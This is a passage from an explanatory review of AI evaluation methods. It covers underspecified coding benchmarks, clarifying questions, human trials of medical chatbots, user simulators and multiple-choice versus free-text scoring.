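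Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this user on the most common type in SWE-chat, the "expert nitpicker", who writes briefly and casually but cares about exact details. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 50.7% of the tasks with complete instructions and 26.7% with the gradual user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. With the gradual user, Opus 4.8 also took 181 steps per task instead of 56, and the cost rose from $5.09 to $11.80.

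Those conversational scores are averages over two versions of the simulated developer, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and one using GPT 5.5. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, who gives the requirements more readily.

| Agent's model | Complete instructions | Neutral user | Nitpicker (Opus 4.7) | Nitpicker (GPT 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
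| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Switching the model that played the nitpicker changed Opus 4.8's score by 8 points, more than the average loss in Kim and colleagues' experiment. As the nitpicker, GPT 5.5 inspected the code four or five times as often as Opus 4.7 and spread its requirements over more messages. But even with the neutral user, the two best agents scored about 20 points lower than with complete instructions, so most of their loss can't be due to the nitpicker's manner.

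Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points. Opus 4.8 solved 38 tasks with complete instructions and an average of 20 in conversation. The 95% confidence interval for its conversational score runs from 20% to 34%, and the same formula gives 40% to 62% for its score with complete instructions. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, but the true drop could be much smaller or larger than 24 points. Sonnet 4.6's drop of 2.5 points is too small to distinguish from no change. Because Raghavendra and colleagues selected tasks with many layers of requirements, the results do not estimate the loss on ordinary requests.

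GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful conversations. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes in code, made even though the agent had understood the requirements. Another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Wrong assumptions made up about 14%, and requirements that the user never mentioned made up about 12%. The rest were for cases where the agent broke something that had worked while handling a new request. In a task on Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of computers, the user specified how to combine certain lists, but the code later lost this behaviour as the agent responded to other requests.

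Agents also make technical mistakes when they get complete instructions, and even the best models failed about half the tasks in that format. The labels therefore can't show how many failures the conversation caused.

In Wu and colleagues' test, which seems to contradict these results, eleven agents resolved between 10% and 32% of 72 tasks after the first message and between 57% and 82% by the eighth. But the simulated user chooses what to say partly based on which hidden tests are still failing, and the conversation continues until they pass or the turns run out. In SWE-Interact, the user knows nothing about the tests and the agent gets one final score. An agent does much better with someone who knows exactly what is still wrong, but most developers don't have that information.

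The first-turn scores also require careful interpretation because 22 of the 72 tasks contain a second bug that the user raises later. Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn, Claude Opus 5 after two and GPT-6-Astra after eight, but GPT-6-Astra's final lead was a single task. Only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents differed significantly after the first turn.

### Why the losses differ

The average loss was 6.4 points in RealSWE and about 24 points for the best two agents in SWE-Interact. The two used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause, but several differences in format probably matter.

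An agent can make up for a vague request if the project contains the missing facts. If a request doesn't say how to handle bad input, for example, the surrounding code may show how the server handles it elsewhere. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures how much of the necessary information agents identify before they write code. The agents were best at working out the intent and scope of a request and weaker on implementation details. Claude Code captured 54.2% of the relevant facts about code structure, and OpenAI's agent Codex captured 42.0%.

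Exact names are especially hard to guess. SWE-bench Pro often includes a separate list of the functions the tests will call, and Kim and colleagues kept this list when they shortened the request. In SWE-Interact, the developer typically mentions such details only after seeing code that doesn't match them.

Late requirements also create extra work, because the agent must revise code it has already written without damaging the parts that were right. This problem is similar to the anchoring on earlier replies described above. In RealSWE, the agent gets less information but never has to revise its code to meet late requirements.

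The size of the drop also varies by model. In RealSWE, each model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score. In SWE-Interact, the two strongest models lost about half of theirs, while Sonnet 4.6 lost little because it had originally solved few of the tasks. Models also differ in how well they handle a brief request. In a SWE-Interact task on importing authors into a library catalogue, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash started from the same short message. A scoring model rated how well each plan covered the full requirements, and gave GPT 5.5's plan 96 out of 100 and Gemini's 19.

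### When tests check something nobody requested

The main objection to tests with vague requests is that a good programmer can fail them when they require a detail the developer never mentioned. For example, if the server should show an error message but the request doesn't say so, an agent that returns an empty result may fail only because the request was incomplete. Some of the failures clearly happen for this reason.

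In one SWE-Interact task, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed sites and checks the address against the list. The hidden tests also called the function with the address alone, which required a built-in list that the user had never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues treat failures of this kind as probable errors in the benchmark.

Missing information accounts for about 12% of the failure labels. If it caused one in eight of Opus 4.8's failures, and those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the model's score would rise from 27% to about 36%, still well below 50.7%. The share of affected conversations could be higher because a failure can have several labels. But the scoring model judged that the final code from Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of their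 failures.

The objection is stronger against RealSWE. The descriptions in SWE-bench Pro include a list of requirements that the tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the text before they removed categories of information from the combined text. Some of the shortened requests must therefore lack facts that the tests depend on. If the objection is right, removing the desired behaviour should have a large effect, as it did.

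The drop in scores in RealSWE measures how often an agent fails to infer what a project's maintainers wanted. That is useful to a company whose developers write short requests, but it is not evidence that the models are worse at programming than their original scores suggest. The models kept about 86% of their original score on average, so in most cases they could infer the missing details or didn't need them.

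Tests can reject correct work even when the required behaviour is clear. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent wrote a function that correctly converted battery voltages to percentages, but the tests called it by a different name. Wu and colleagues allow a revised test in such cases. It must pass on the agent's code and fail on the original code, and a reviewing model must confirm that it checks the same behaviour. The judging model proposes the revisions. It requested them in about one run in seven, and 51.2% of the requests succeeded.

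The objection is much weaker when the agent can get the missing fact, because a good agent would notice that the fact was missing and ask for it.

### Whether agents ask when they should

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half on databases and half on software projects. In each task, people removed or obscured three to five facts, or introduced contradictions. A database question might ask for quick pit stops in motor racing without saying how short a stop must be to count as quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about the planned gaps and replied that any others were irrelevant.

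In the table, a task counts as a success if any of the model's three attempts passed. "Gaps found" is the share of the planned gaps that the agent asked about.

| Model | Databases: complete information | Databases: must ask | Gaps found | Software: complete information | Software: must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
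| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The first column for each kind of task shows that the models could usually do the work when they had the facts. Since they could get the facts by asking, the failures show a real weakness in noticing what was missing and asking for it.

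But the size of the drop depends heavily on the design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking questions, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. If an agent independently finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, it will find all four only 14% of the time. With three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 36%, close to Opus 4.6's actual score on databases. So a moderate rate of missed questions can produce a very low pass rate. Real requests with one gap, or with gaps that an agent can safely guess, would produce a smaller drop.

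When an agent can ask questions also matters. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Many gaps become visible only as the agent works. For example, "quick pit stops" looks like an ordinary search condition until the agent finds that the database doesn't define "quick".

The earlier *Ambig-SWE*, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), found that interaction could improve results on underspecified software tasks by up to 74% compared with no interaction. SWE-Interact is a poor test of clarifying questions, even though its agents can message the user at any time. Its simulated developer dislikes long interviews and often answers early questions by telling the agent to use its own judgement, so an agent gains little by asking for every detail at the start.

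In the SWE-chat logs, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their messages. Asking first might have prevented some of those corrections. But the 3% rate isn't necessarily too low, because many messages need no clarification, and some developers may find it easier to react to a draft than to answer questions about code that doesn't exist yet.

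*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, warns that excess questions can take up the user's time without improving the result. In HiL-Bench, 44% to 74% of the models' questions did not concern a gap that the test's designers had planned, although some may have been reasonable questions that the designers had not anticipated.

*CONTRA* (2026) proposes a way to choose which questions to ask. The system writes programs based on different possible answers to a question and runs them. If the programs behave differently, the question is worth asking. For the crashing server, an empty result and an error message would lead to different behaviour, so the system should ask which one the developer wants, but it doesn't need to ask what to call an internal variable. On a benchmark of clarifying questions, all four models tested, including GPT-5.5, best balanced asking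 necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones when they used this method.

Training can help as well. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the others they tested, with a reward for each question about a planned gap and a penalty for each question that wasn't. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its performance on the other, though each test set contained only 30 tasks.

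## Tests of people using AI

Most of the experiments described so far had either no user or a language model playing the user. Only experiments with real people can measure what people learn from a model or accomplish with it.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

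The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the three models the complete scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap was smaller for the level of care, where the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%.

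According to the paper's abstract, the chatbot users did no better than the control group on either question, but they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on the level of care.

Scores on exam questions predicted these results poorly. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly in the matching scenario.

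### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up during each conversation, which splits the gap into two stages.

| Model | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one in conversation | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

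The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the first column to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. Details that the user left out cannot directly explain the second drop, because the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition by then. Missing information therefore directly accounts for less than half of the total gap of at least 60 points. It may also have contributed indirectly, for example by leading a chatbot to mention the right condition alongside several wrong ones.

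To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant in the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In the remaining nine conversations (30%), the participant never added to an incomplete description. That share is close to the 31% of all conversations in which no relevant condition came up. The match could be a coincidence, because the sample is small and the chatbots also made mistakes. In two replies, the chatbot focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little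 reason to list other conditions.

In one example, two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign, and GPT-4o did not ask the first about it. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent treatment of very similar messages, although the messages differed on this vital fact.

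Errors in the second stage had a different cause. Participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct.

The scoring rule also contributed to the second loss. It counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong conditions. Someone who named only one or two conditions had fewer chances of a match than a chatbot that mentioned several, so some of the loss would have occurred even if participants had chosen as well as the chatbot did.

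### Models given only part of a case

A tester can study how a model handles missing information without involving a user, by giving the model a case in stages. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models this way on 29 published cases. The models first received basics such as age and symptoms and had to select the plausible explanations, known as a differential diagnosis. They then received examination findings and laboratory results, and chose tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

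The hospital group's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

These figures appear to use different scoring rules. The 80% comes from a strict rule that counts an answer as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. Models also failed on up to 40% of final diagnoses under that rule, according to Peter Attia MD, a health website that discusses the study. The 90% is consistent with ordinary accuracy, which gives partial credit. The website reports ordinary accuracy of around 75% on differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the difference between the two stages at about 21 points.

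The strict rule makes long lists especially hard. If a model judged each of six options correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right in 18% of cases. A final diagnosis usually has fewer correct options than a differential.

Even the 21-point difference can't be attributed to missing information, because the question also changed. Listing everything a symptom could mean is a different task from naming the best explanation. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask the same question while varying how much of the case is provided. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. That may be right, but a model can also fail the strict rule by including one diagnosis too many.

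Other studies suggest that models can cope with sparse information. Attia's site describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, matched or beat physicians, including on real emergency cases. Its advantage was greatest at the first assessment, when the least information was available. Rao and colleagues switched off optional reasoning settings, so their results show how the models perform by default and may understate what they can do.

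The best model can also depend on how much of the case the tester provides. In Ma and colleagues' (2026) test on low back pain, ChatGPT 5.1 showed stronger reasoning with structured case information, while DeepSeek V3.2 did better with only the patient's main complaint.

### Newer models and trained users

Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available, so the percentages don't show how well a patient would do with a chatbot in late 2026. But the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add only about five points on that measure. A newer model would have to improve mainly by asking for missing facts and making its best suggestion easier to recognise.

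In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models ask for such facts. In July 2026 they gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted conversations that each begin with a harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped dose of insulin and abnormal breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

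In 9 of the 12 pairings of model and script, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, the number of pairings with this early advice fell from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply.

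Hua and colleagues point out that early advice is not always unsafe. The models also corrected dangerous plans, such as sleeping off the symptoms, in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction. Each script ran only once in each condition and no real patients took part, so the counts show that the problem still occurs but not how common it is.

The experiment also makes it harder to blame users for leaving out information. Doctors learn to find out what patients don't think to mention. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctor reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's own account alone. A test that begins with the complete scenario doesn't measure the skill of obtaining that account.

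Even people with medical training may not benefit from using a model. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians with or without it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a more recent trial with 68 medical students, had the opposite result. Students with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood-vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students had much more to gain from help on that case, whereas Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that people could easily look up.

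A much larger trial with members of the public, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, finished in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people and compared a language model with ordinary internet search. The model was DeepSeek, according to Veeva's listing of the trial. The planned comparisons also include participants' first guesses, the model alone and doctors, which could separate the model's own performance from how much it helps its users.

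### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

In the medical trial, participants had to decide which details to mention and then name conditions without a list of options. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made both steps easier. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and participants saw the full question and the answer options. They answered some questions alone and others after talking to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. They could use the chatbot however they liked and earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

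For comparison, each model answered every question 50 times by itself. Its accuracy differed from the joint accuracy of person and model by 21 percentage points on average when it could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could write freely. Roughly half of the apparent effect of adding a person therefore came from restricting the model's answer to one letter.

The rest of the difference was an improvement in some cases and a decline in others. In mathematics, people did better with GPT-4o than without it, but GPT-4o alone did better still. Llama 3.1-8B's mathematics scores did not fall further when people used it. The participants made some questions less clear, but also caught some of the model's mistakes. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of all questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, people were more accurate on only 15% and less accurate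 on 57%.

As a result, the gap between the two models shrank. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models worked alone and answered in free text. Its lead fell to 9 points when participants went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. A company might reasonably reject a small, cheap model after seeing the 25-point gap but choose it after seeing the smaller gaps.

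Model-alone scores were also poor predictors of which questions people using the model would get right. The correlation between the two was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if adding a person had not affected accuracy.

One reason is that most conversations did not resemble a benchmark test. In only 34% of them, the participant gave the chatbot the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it. In others, participants asked a related question or left out a number needed for the calculation.

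Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that participants using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%, so in most cases the participant had no correct answer to accept. In the medical trial, by contrast, at least half of the wrong final answers came after a relevant condition had been mentioned in the conversation. One likely explanation is that people recognise a correct answer more easily when it matches one of four printed options.

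Overall, the chatbots in ChatBench helped. Participants who tried a question first and then consulted a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This does not contradict the medical trial, because ChatBench compared chatbot users with people working unaided, whereas the trial compared them with people who could search the web.

### Developers at work

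Performance on a question that takes a few minutes is weak evidence of whether AI speeds up a job that takes hours. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, studied whether AI sped up the work of 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

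The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistaken impression is still a reason to measure time instead of asking people how much they saved.

METR began a second experiment later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. It published early results in February 2026 in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

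METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because a randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without it.

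Faster coding may also fail to produce a matching increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. Developers still have to review and test the code and decide what is worth releasing, which could explain the difference. Counts of coding activity can also overstate progress if developers split the same work into more, smaller changes. A coding benchmark would measure little of this, because someone has already chosen the agent's task and the test ends when the code passes.

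### Whether simulated users can replace people

Testing an AI with simulated users costs far less than running a trial with people, and it avoids the problem of participants who refuse to work without AI. Its usefulness depends on whether it leads to the same conclusions as tests with people.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares user simulators with real users in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers divided each user's request into separate pieces of information and recorded when each piece appeared. Real users revealed 56% of the information in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to act as users, revealed 70% to 77%. An assistant tested with these simulators therefore has less to find out than it would with real people. The comparison excludes conversations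 in which the user sent only one message.

Laban and Hayashi's simulator, by contrast, reveals the task too slowly. But the slow pace alone probably doesn't explain their results, since splitting an instruction into just two messages did similar harm.

Gul and colleagues also counted how many simulated conversations were good enough to use. A conversation had to convey at least 80% of the information, end properly and avoid basic faults such as word-for-word repetition. At least one of three detection programs also had to classify the user's messages as written by a person. GPT-5.6 Sol met this standard in 6.7% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator built for the purpose.

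They trained their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the request and for fooling a detector, which they kept retraining so that the simulator could not keep fooling it in the same way. UserLM-2.0's conversations met the standard 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. The gap was widest for complicated requests. With seven pieces of information to convey, UserLM-2.0 succeeded in 12.6% of conversations, compared with 82% for real users.

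A simulator can sound human and still mispredict how well people will do. To test prediction directly, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate ChatBench participants, using conversations about 237 of the questions and keeping the other 159 for the test. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on individual questions correlated with that of real people using the same chatbot.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1-8B |
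|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than a test in which the model answered alone in free text, because it made too few of the mistakes that people make. Training raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26, but the advantage over the free-text test was only 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Llama. The test questions covered the same subjects as the training questions, and the chatbots were the same, so predictions for a new task or chatbot could easily be worse.

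The medical trial shows how misleading an untrained simulator can be. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas the real participants' choices varied.

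The simulated patients also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find difficult. Their scores for each scenario were weakly related to real participants' scores on the level of care and unrelated on naming conditions, though these estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would still have greatly overestimated how often users could name a relevant condition, and would have had little idea which cases to fix first.

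## Multiple choice, forced answers and free text

Seeing the answer options probably helped people in ChatBench recognise a correct answer, and the options change the task for a model too. They narrow down the possible answers, and many tests then accept only a letter as a reply. This usually raises scores, but on some questions it lowers them sharply.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference with notation. Let Q be a question and A_Q the set of all its correct answers. A model F answers with a response R = F(Q), which is correct if R belongs to A_Q. For the gas bill, A_Q includes "£30", "thirty pounds" and every sentence with the same meaning. Nobody can write out all of these answers, so a computer can't check a free response by looking it up in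 a list.

A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by giving the model more than Q. It supplies one correct answer a and n wrong answers w₁ to wₙ, so the model's response becomes

R̂ = F(Q, {a, w₁, …, wₙ}).

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the scorer accepts only the correct option. But the model only has to distinguish that option from the wrong ones, rather than produce a correct answer itself.

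Suppose a model miscalculates the third tenant's share as £36. If the question is free text, it fails. If the options are £24, £30, £60 and £75, it can see that its answer is wrong and try again. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually work out an answer first and, if it matches none of the options, start again or consider each option in turn.

### Answering without the question

The options alone can also reveal the answer. To measure this, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on questions left out of training.

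| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each question used to have four options, and other researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The updated version has only one wrong option per question, so there is no odd one out, but the trained model still chose correctly 83% of the time.

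MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the extra wrong options. The trained model scored about four times the chance rate on MMLU-Pro but only about one and a half times on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to recognise.

The experiment shows that a model can score high on these benchmarks with less knowledge than the questions seem to require. But the 41% doesn't measure how much of MMLU-Pro ordinary models get right by such shortcuts. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the options alone before its special training, and a model that can see the question may not use the shortcuts at all. A developer could also teach a model these patterns by accident, by training it on many similar questions.

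### Grading free answers

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The model under test gets the question without options and replies in its own words. A second model is given the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than ordinary language-model judging, in which the judge often has no correct answer and must work out for itself whether the reply is right.

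The researchers tested the method on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because a program can reliably check free responses to them by recognising equivalent mathematical expressions. They scored Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, in several ways and compared the results with the program's verdicts.

Their measure of agreement was Scott's π, defined as

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

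where P_o is the share of questions on which two methods agree and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
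| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The 0.26 means that success on the multiple-choice version of a problem is a poor guide to whether the model can produce the answer. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but failed to produce the right answer in free text. Grading error does not explain the 0.26, since a computer can compare letters perfectly.

When the model had to judge each option separately, its estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods must have disagreed on roughly 28% of the questions, because their agreement coefficient (π) was 0.43 and each marked about half the answers correct. Two tests can therefore give a model nearly the same average score while marking it correct on different questions.

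Mathematics has unusually clear answers, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models used for answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to consider.

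Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer and makes sense without the options. Keeping only such questions cut the data by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. A summary, a translation or a computer program can be correct in many ways, so it needs another kind of scoring. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague reply or several answers at once.

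### Levels and rankings

If every model lost the same number of points when the answer options were removed, the model with the best multiple-choice score would still rank first. One model overtakes another only if it loses fewer points and the difference is larger than the original gap between their scores.

Chandak and colleagues found this among the 17 models they compared, and some of the changes were statistically significant. The open-weight models R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise.

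Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options. The chatbots had web search and answered questions about stories that the BBC had published the same day. Most of the study used five options per question, but on one day the researchers also asked the questions without options, and three language models compared the free-text answers with the correct ones. Across 850 pairs of responses, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which model judged the answers.

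The results may differ partly because the chatbots that were already behind lost the most, which widened the gaps. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22 points, while Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest, lost 13 and 11. Scores in the main part of the study ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%, so most of the chatbots were also further apart than in a comparison of 17 models. However, the top three were within 2 points of each other, which is about three of the 150 questions in the format test, so their order could easily have changed by chance.

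The models' training may matter as well. Chandak and colleagues suggest that commercial models rise because developers optimise them for chat. All six chatbots in the news study are commercial, so it lacked the open-weight models that moved down most in the earlier study.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that training can raise scores in one format alone. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. The open-weight model GLM4-9B got all four versions right for only 12.1% of the questions. Training on multiple choice mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and left this figure largely unchanged, whereas training on all four formats raised it to 19.6%. Some of the inconsistency comes from the rewriting, because about 8% of the rewritten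 questions that human reviewers checked no longer had the same answer.

A buyer can trust a multiple-choice ranking more when the score gaps are large and the models had similar training. But the scores are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot will answer correctly when a user asks a question without listing possible answers.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers with health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. They reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*, that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

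Many readers took the result as a finding about the product. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, called it a clear risk to patients and did not discuss the answer format. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the test's design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes appeared in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or added a friend's reassurance that the symptoms were minor. ChatGPT Health had to explain its advice in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one letter:

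- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

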